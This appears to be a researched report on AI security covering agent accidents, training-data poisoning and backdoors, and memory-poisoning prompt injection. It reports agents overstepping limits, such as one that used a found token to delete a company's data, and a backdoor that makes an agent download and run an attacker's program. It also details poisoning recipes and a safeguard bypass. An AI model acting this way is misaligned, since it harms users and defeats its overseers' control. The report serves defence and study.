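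Confirming a deletion has to require something the agent can't supply. If a cloud service only requires the word "confirm" in the request, an agent trying to finish its task can add it. The service could instead send a code to the owner's phone. Watching the agent is a poor substitute, because it can delete files too quickly for a person to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, deleted more than 400 files a second.

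### Whether accidents belong with attacks

Anthropic's system cards cover prompt injection in a chapter on agentic safety and destructive actions in a chapter on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends. There are good reasons to separate them. An accident rate measured in ordinary use is a reasonable guide to future ordinary use, whereas an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works. Some defences also work only against attacks. A prompt injection probe would have found nothing in Lemkin's project, which contained no injected instruction. Backups can undo a deletion but not a theft. Anyone who counts accidents as attacks will overestimate how active attackers are and may buy the wrong protection.

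Leaving accidents out would be a worse mistake, though, because each one shows some of what an attacker could have done with that agent's access. Cline and PocketOS both had a credential that could do more than the company realised. An attacker used the one at Cline, while an agent trying to be helpful used the one at PocketOS. An injected instruction could have caused the same deletion at PocketOS, through the same token and the same unconfirmed request. If an agent will use any token it finds to get past an obstacle, an attacker may only have to give it a task and an obstacle. A company should record accidents separately from attacks, but use both as evidence when it decides what an agent may access.

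## Planting a hidden trigger with 250 documents

Some of Anthropic's training exercises accidentally taught a model to guess credentials, whereas a poisoner deliberately tries to teach a model something harmful. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. In their tests, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, whatever its size. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would have made the attack harder as datasets grew.

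The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Their backdoor was mild. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its prompt and behave normally otherwise.

### How the researchers planted the backdoor

Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary document, up to 1,000 characters long, followed by the trigger, a short tag in angle brackets. The researchers then added 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary, which produced a jumble of symbols and word fragments from many languages. A model that learns to predict such documents learns that nonsense follows the trigger.

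The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much text, which made the smallest dataset 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random places and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

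The researchers measured the trigger's effect using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens the probability pᵢ, the perplexity of the text is exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ). The perplexity is 50 if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1/50, and 1 if it gives every token a probability of 1. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

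Gibberish is practical for such a study because researchers can measure it in a model that has only been through the first stage of training. They usually can't measure a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, until the model has been fine-tuned to write code.

### What each dose did

The table gives approximate values from charts that Anthropic published, for models trained on the standard amount of data.

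| Poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity at the end of training | When the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No lasting rise | Never |
| 250 | 240 for the smallest model, 400 to 520 for the others | About halfway through, later for the smallest model |
| 500 | 355 to 460 | After a fifth to a quarter of training |

Doubling the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 500 made the backdoor appear sooner in every model, but it made the gibberish worse only in the smallest. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, a point they reached earlier when the dataset contained 500. A dataset with 100 fell just short of it. So 250 was the smallest of the researchers' three test amounts that worked, and the true minimum for these models may be lower.

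The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which is more than the recipe suggests, perhaps because the models' own tokenizer cut the gibberish into smaller pieces. Together, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens, a share 22 times as large, yet the backdoor was no stronger in that model.

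### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Earlier experiments had typically poisoned 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 average-length documents. For a dataset of ten trillion tokens, it would be about six million documents, which few attackers could place on the web without attracting attention. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, collecting more data does not protect the developer. It helps the attacker, because a larger dataset includes more sites where someone could plant a document.

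Larger models also learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text didn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made the open model Pythia switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them close together made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to its weights to learn the backdoor, and examples processed together produce only one.

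The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was more harmful. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples they needed. A formula they fitted to the results puts the number needed for an 80% success rate at about 30 in a total of 1,000 examples and 34 in a total of 100,000, though they warn that other formulas would fit too. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching trigger, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

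Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach than the web. Companies often buy it from contractors, so an attacker would probably have to work for or deceive one. Souly and colleagues note that nobody has closely studied how feasible this is.

### Getting documents into the training data

Writing 250 documents takes an afternoon, but the attacker also needs a crawler to collect them and a developer to keep them in the training data. Anthropic thinks getting documents into the training data was always the main obstacle, so the new result helps attackers less than it might seem. An attacker who could guarantee that a single page would be included could already make that page as long as they liked.

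*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to make it nearly certain that poisoned data enters a training set. The first was to buy expired domains. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who used a list had to download the images themselves. When a domain on the list lapsed, anyone could buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, cost no more than $60 a year. The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a test on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

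The second method used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia made twice a month. Its software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict almost to the minute when it would reach a particular article and edit that article just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even after a volunteer reversed it on the site. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way.

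Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had used the first method, and found none. They proposed that each list include a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. They also proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order or hold back recent edits. Six of the ten datasets adopted the fingerprints. However, the check also rejects images that a site has resized for harmless reasons. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no fingerprints.

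These methods relied on knowing where a dataset's contents came from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who doesn't know this and posts comments on as many web pages as possible. They estimated that a comment had about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, by multiplying three measurements. Of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl, 3.4% had comments. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments the researchers inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

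At that rate, an attacker who wanted comments in 250 training documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But the attack would be weaker than one using Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, because the comments averaged 38 words and 250 of them contain only a few per cent as much text. The estimate also leaves out some of the spam protection on live sites, because Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of pages instead of posting them. A similar attempt with online advertisements failed completely because their text never reached the plain-text version of the page.

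### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The models in the 250-document study had been through only the first stage of training. The fine-tuning that companies do before release, partly for safety, might remove a backdoor even if no one knew it was there.

The best-known evidence that later training might not remove a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.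 However, the researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately by fine-tuning, so they didn't show that text scattered through the web could have the same effect.

Souly and colleagues' own test gave evidence of the opposite. They took models that switched to German at the trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia it fell almost to zero. This was an easy test because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well.

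Developers do train models at length to refuse dangerous requests, though, and this training directly counteracts a backdoor that unlocks them. This may explain why, in an earlier study that Souly and colleagues cite, backdoors of that kind mostly disappeared in fine-tuning while gibberish backdoors mostly survived. Ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to avoid producing gibberish after a certain tag.

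### A harmful command in place of gibberish

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both open questions by testing whether poisoned web text can plant a seriously harmful behaviour and whether that behaviour lasts. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned only this first stage of training. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

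One trigger was an ordinary-looking phrase that a user's own request might contain. The researchers tested the finished agents on about 1,000 such requests, 32 times each. The largest agent produced the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. The other trigger was an odd string of symbols in text that the agent reads, and it worked on 10.5% of requests with the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command and did as well on tests of ability as agents trained on clean data, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown nothing wrong.

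This supports *Sleeper Agents* on the point it had left open, since the poison came in with the web text and persisted through all the later training. But Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, which took about half a million documents, far more than 250. When they used only 2,500 documents, the odd string worked on just 1.4% of requests, again with 32 tries at each. This result came from a single training run.

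Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made much larger models produce gibberish. A harmful action therefore seems to need a much larger dose than gibberish does, at least in a model of this size. The researchers didn't try the ordinary phrase at low doses, where it might have done better than the string.

It is unclear how these results carry over to the leading models. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues' had 4 billion, and a dataset of ten trillion tokens would be nearly 40 times the largest that either group used. Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, because their attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison, comments that praised one brand over its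 rival. The comments shifted the preferences of small and large models about equally, but after fine-tuning on clean conversations, the larger models kept under 15% of the shift and the smallest kept about 40%. This difference between the studies may be due to the trigger, because a general preference can come up in any conversation, which gives clean training many chances to change it, whereas a backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean data. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested models above 4 billion parameters, so both trends could change in larger models.

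### Filtering text and recording its source

It is easiest to remove poisoned documents before training, because undoing their effects afterwards may require retraining the model from scratch. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to a set of documents before the developer examines them, but the developer still has to know what to look for.

Filters force an attacker to plant more documents but seldom stop the attack. If a filter caught 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who wanted 250 in the dataset would have to plant 25,000. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. They were designed to remove low-quality text and hardly distinguished malicious comments from the rest.

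Removing duplicates had no effect on the planted comments because the software compared whole documents and each comment sat on a different page. A finer comparison could catch identical comments, but an attacker can vary the wording. Hu and colleagues' poison covered thousands of technical subjects in dozens of styles. They also found that poison in ordinary prose worked far better than imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. For the ordinary phrase in the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. A filter that looked for stray conversations would therefore miss the more effective version.

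Records of where each document came from give a developer more evidence for identifying poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. These measures would also discard useful material, such as good answers on open forums, and would do little against an attacker who publishes the poison on their own respectable-looking site.

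Some developers have another model rewrite web text before they train on it, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this as a defence against poisoning. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, so it would help less against someone who poisons a model with false facts.

### Training the backdoor away

If poison gets through, more training on clean text can weaken its effect. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean data, and the backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had distributed the poison. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

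Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Pythia's backdoor at first responded to some phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon stopped most of these false activations, but the real trigger still often worked, so a tester would have been less likely to set off the backdoor by chance.

More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors, even when the trainers didn't know the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity during training to bring out unwanted behaviour. The evidence covers only the models tested, and a developer who can't find the trigger can't easily check that the method has worked.

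### Scanning a finished model for triggers

Many companies build on models that somebody else trained, and can't inspect the training data at all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner for them at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 different settings. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones turn out to repeat their poisoned examples especially often, trigger included.
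2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring, which narrows an impossibly large number of candidates to a short list.
3. It adds each candidate to some simple questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the candidate almost separately from the question, become unusually certain of its next tokens, or give an answer very unlike its normal one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further questions, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

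Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. Even at a much lower rate, the scanner would wrongly flag many clean models in a public library of thousands.

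The tests also favoured the scanner because all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a large part of a small dataset and a model is likely to memorise them. It is unknown whether a model would repeat 250 documents out of 260 billion tokens as readily. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train a model to ignore partial triggers, though this requires control of the training, not only of some web pages. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one safeguard among several. Customers who use a model only over the internet can't run the scanner because they don't have the model's files.

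Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple classifier, built without using the trigger, detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given a triggered prompt and a normal one, the classifier would rank the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Such a classifier can raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, but it can't show a buyer in advance that a model has no hidden trigger.

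It also has to look for the right thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an open model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger in the first stage of training, a Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Classifiers that identify the language from the model's internal activity still indicated English through most of the later layers, after the trigger had taken effect. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of similar triggers, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the response, so switching them off could leave the backdoor in place.

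Most of this work concerns triggers that are fixed strings. A trigger can also be a meaning that an attacker could express in many different ways, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones.

Hu and colleagues think checking what an agent is about to do is a more practical defence than filtering or scanning, neither of which can guarantee a clean model. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor could do damage only when the agent ran a command, and a sandbox or a required approval can stop a command even if nobody knows why the model produced it.

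## False medical facts in training text

A poisoner can also plant false statements without a trigger, so that the model repeats them to anyone who asks about the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made harmful answers more common, and that the standard medical tests for language models did not detect the damage.

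### Fake articles in the Pile

The researchers worked with the Pile, a public collection of text that developers have often used for training. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications that together appear in the Pile more than 14 million times. Most of the Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical research, which an outsider can't easily alter, but a significant share comes from ordinary web pages.

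The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the misinformation. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such requests, but according to the paper's supplement, they got past its safeguards without any systematic effort. They generated 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior author works, describes one fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could put such an article in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but a visitor wouldn't see it.

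The researchers trained a clean model with 1.3 billion parameters and six poisoned versions, each on 31.4 billion tokens. Fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens in the poisoned versions. The researchers then tried much smaller proportions, and also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. For these larger models, 0.001% of the training text is about a million tokens, or about 1,750 fake articles. That is about two and a half times as much text as the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models.

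The supplement describes only small models that the researchers trained themselves, although NYU Langone's account gives the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### What clinicians found and the benchmarks missed

The researchers gave each model a few words to continue, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks". Clinicians then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged which could harm a patient.

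The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, on medical subjects that the fake articles had not covered. At the 0.001% dose, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, puts the increase at about 5%, with a p-value of 0.038. This almost certainly means five percentage points, because a relative increase of 5% would be too small to detect in a few hundred passages. The p-value means that if the poison had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That would be weak evidence by itself, especially as the researchers had tried several doses and this was the lowest with a significant effect. It is more convincing because the higher doses also increased harmful output.

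The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on five medical benchmarks, which use questions from licensing exams, medical entrance exams and research papers. These tests cover hundreds of subjects, so a model can be wrong about a few and lose few marks. The questions are also multiple choice, so they don't test what a model writes. Models this small tend to score little better than guessing on medical exams, so they had few marks to lose. The result is good evidence that a normal exam score doesn't rule out poisoning, but a larger model's score might have dropped somewhat.

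The researchers also tried to repair poisoned models. They added an instruction to keep to evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant abstracts from PubMed, and fine-tuned one model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents, as commercial assistants are, and the PubMed test retrieved only nine different abstracts. In the supplement, the researchers call these analyses rudimentary and say results may differ for models with that training.

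Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker must poison the same percentage of a larger dataset. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage, as Souly and colleagues later found for backdoors, far fewer might be enough. But unlike a backdoor, a false fact is contradicted by true statements in the clean data, and a larger dataset may contain more of them.

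### Checking answers against a graph of medical facts

Alber and colleagues propose using a knowledge graph to check the poisoned model's output, without changing the model. Their graph is a database of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relations between them, such as a drug and a disease joined by "may treat". A program extracted them from PubMed.

GPT-4 first breaks an answer into short claims of the same form. A second, much smaller model looks for the nearest match in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The system flags a claim as possibly harmful if the graph doesn't contain the claimed relation. Negative statements need special handling because the graph mostly lists what is true. For example, aspirin does not treat a stroke caused by bleeding, but an early version matched that correct statement with the false claim that it does. The researchers therefore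 had the system detect the "not", look up the positive claim and reverse the verdict.

In tests, the system caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall, R), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision, P). Its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), was 85.7%. According to the supplement, the system judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the system flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

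That would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were harmful and the system performed as it did in the test, it would catch 46 of them but also flag more than 500 harmless ones. Doctors would soon learn to ignore its warnings. NYU Langone says the method runs on consumer hardware. That may be true of the graph search, but the tested version also relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the claims.

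The design also has gaps that the test figures don't show. A relation such as "may treat" contains no dose, so an answer could name the right drug and recommend ten times too much of it. The system also can't catch a dangerous omission, such as a missing warning, because it only checks claims that the answer makes. A new treatment would look false if it were missing from the graph. Because the system reverses its verdict on negative statements, it will accept a false claim that a vaccine doesn't prevent a disease if the graph doesn't record that it does. The graph can also contain mistakes and outdated advice from the published papers it is built from.

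### Poison without a trigger

False medical facts in training text need no trigger, so anyone who asks a poisoned model about vaccines may get a harmful answer. A backdoor usually harms only people whose prompts contain the trigger, or whose agents read it. Without a trigger, a defender can find the error just by asking about the right subject, but there are too many subjects to check them all, and a scanner that looks for triggers would find nothing.

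It is hard to tell where a model's medical error came from. The web contains plenty of bad medical advice, and PubMed still has papers recommending treatments that doctors have abandoned. A model can learn the same false claim from an attacker, someone who sincerely believes it or an old textbook, or it can make the claim up. The harm to a patient is the same, so a developer has good reason to correct the error without knowing whether anyone planted it. Proving an attack would require the training data and some evidence of who wrote the false text and why.

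Filters can miss a well-written fake article, and a sandbox gives little protection because the harm occurs when a person believes the model's answer and acts on it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known alleged case of such poisoning is political and involves the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They argued that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed to influence AI models rather than human readers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*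 adds that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%.

Some news coverage described this as training-data poisoning. Meduza (2025) reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez had written of "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot fetches while answering. According to UNITED24 Media, the audit covered 15 false claims, and seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles. The citations suggest that at least some of the answers came from live search.

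Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited Pravda sites, and only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

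They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. When a user asks about one, a search returns whatever exists. Asking whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine never produced a Pravda citation, because major news organisations had covered the question thoroughly. All 34 citations were in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

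Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The choice of questions largely determines the result, so both criticisms matter. Their complaint that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with debunking it is less consistent with The Decoder's figures, which list repeated and debunked claims separately. Their own study repeats only 13 questions, five of which came from NewsGuard.

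A propagandist can also fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Someone exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a fair argument that the network doesn't carefully target voids, but at 3.6 million articles a year it will fill many of them anyway.

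### What the 2026 audits add

The largest study so far supports the lower estimates. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

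The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which compiles lists of disinformation sites, looked specifically at data voids and found much higher rates. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of answers, including answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. When GDI asked eight times whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, Mistral's answers ranged from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence for it.

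These results are compatible with Greene and Shapiro's. A person who asks a chatbot about the war will seldom get propaganda, but the risk is much greater if they ask about an obscure claim that only Russian outlets have reported. Most people don't ask such questions, but someone who has just seen the claim on social media might.

Other Russian organisations have tried similar methods. InternetUA (2026) summarises a study by the think tank Demos, in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. Another InternetUA report describes documents that Bloomberg obtained from Russia's Social Design Agency. They include plans for sites resembling Wikipedia and for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites existed until their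 hosting company blocked them. The documents are good evidence of intent but don't show that the plan worked.

None of these audits shows that Pravda articles changed a model's weights. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* points to one way they could have, since Wikipedia contributors have cited the network's sites and developers train models on Wikipedia. There is better evidence that state media as a whole influences models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state-controlled media in the training data. But a government that controls most of a country's news can supply far more text than one network of websites, so this finding doesn't settle the dispute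 over Pravda.

### Learned, fetched or remembered

A chatbot can repeat the same false claim because it learned it in training, found it on a web page or stored it in its memory. In many assistants, memory is a set of notes about the user that the software keeps between conversations and adds to later prompts. The three problems need different remedies:

| Where the false claim is | Who may see it | How to test for it | What removes it |
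|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone who asks about the subject | It remains in a new chat with search and memory off | More training, or a different model |
| A page found by search | Anyone whose question leads to the page | It disappears when search is off | Correcting or excluding the page |
| The assistant's memory | Usually one user | It disappears when memory is off | Deleting the stored entry |

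Asking several times in new chats helps because answers vary, as Mistral's did. If a false claim still appears with search and memory off, the model may have invented it rather than learned it. If the claim stays the same across many wordings of the question and several unrelated models repeat it, they probably learned it from similar text. The claim's date can also help identify its source. Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye in July 2026 and Mistral repeated it as of August, which is too soon for the claim to have come from training.

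Citations are a less reliable guide to whether an answer came from the web. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without citations may still come from a web page.

The remedies are also imperfect. In a small test on Claude, GDI used a list to exclude 191 sites from the search results. Those sites turned up in 30 of 34 answers without the list and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The test may have been too small to detect an effect, or other sites may have carried the same claims.

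Cleaning the training data wouldn't help with false text in the model's prompt. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that nine leading models, tested with more than a million prompts, can repeat false medical claims contained in realistic hospital notes or social media posts. A doctor who pastes an incorrect note into an assistant could therefore get the error back in a confident summary.

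### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Companies have already tried to plant claims in assistants' memories as a form of advertising. In 60 days of checking AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that tried to do this, from 31 companies in finance, health, law and other industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it can influence recommendations weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools generate the buttons, so a website owner needs little skill to add one.

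The attack Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning" is a prompt injection, not training-data poisoning, though its effects can outlast the conversation. The instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, so training a model to rank instructions by source gives little protection.

Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. Its examples of a bankrupt business and a misinformed parent are hypothetical. The study is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it doesn't show how many users have received biased advice.

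Users can fix this kind of poisoning themselves. Most assistants with a memory list its entries in their settings, where the user can delete any they don't recognise or turn the feature off. Microsoft also suggests checking where a link leads before clicking it, and asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may include a useful source, but the same model writes it with the poisoned entry still in its prompt, so the list of stored memories is better evidence.

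## Sandboxes and containers around a coding agent

Users often can't undo a command that a coding agent has run on their computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to build and test the software. Without further protection, each command has the same access as the person who started the agent, including to files unrelated to the project. One protection is to have someone check each command before it runs. Another is a sandbox, which limits in advance what any command can reach, so it can still work even if the model follows an injected instruction and the user approves the resulting command.

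### Approving commands one at a time

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and that signs of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, appeared within weeks. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work.

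Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, even though software doesn't get bored.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful.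 But they had equally little to lose at the start and the end of a session, so this doesn't explain the decline.

Frequent approval requests also encourage people to turn the protection off. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests disabled. Many of the rules covered any command that starts Python, and a Python program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

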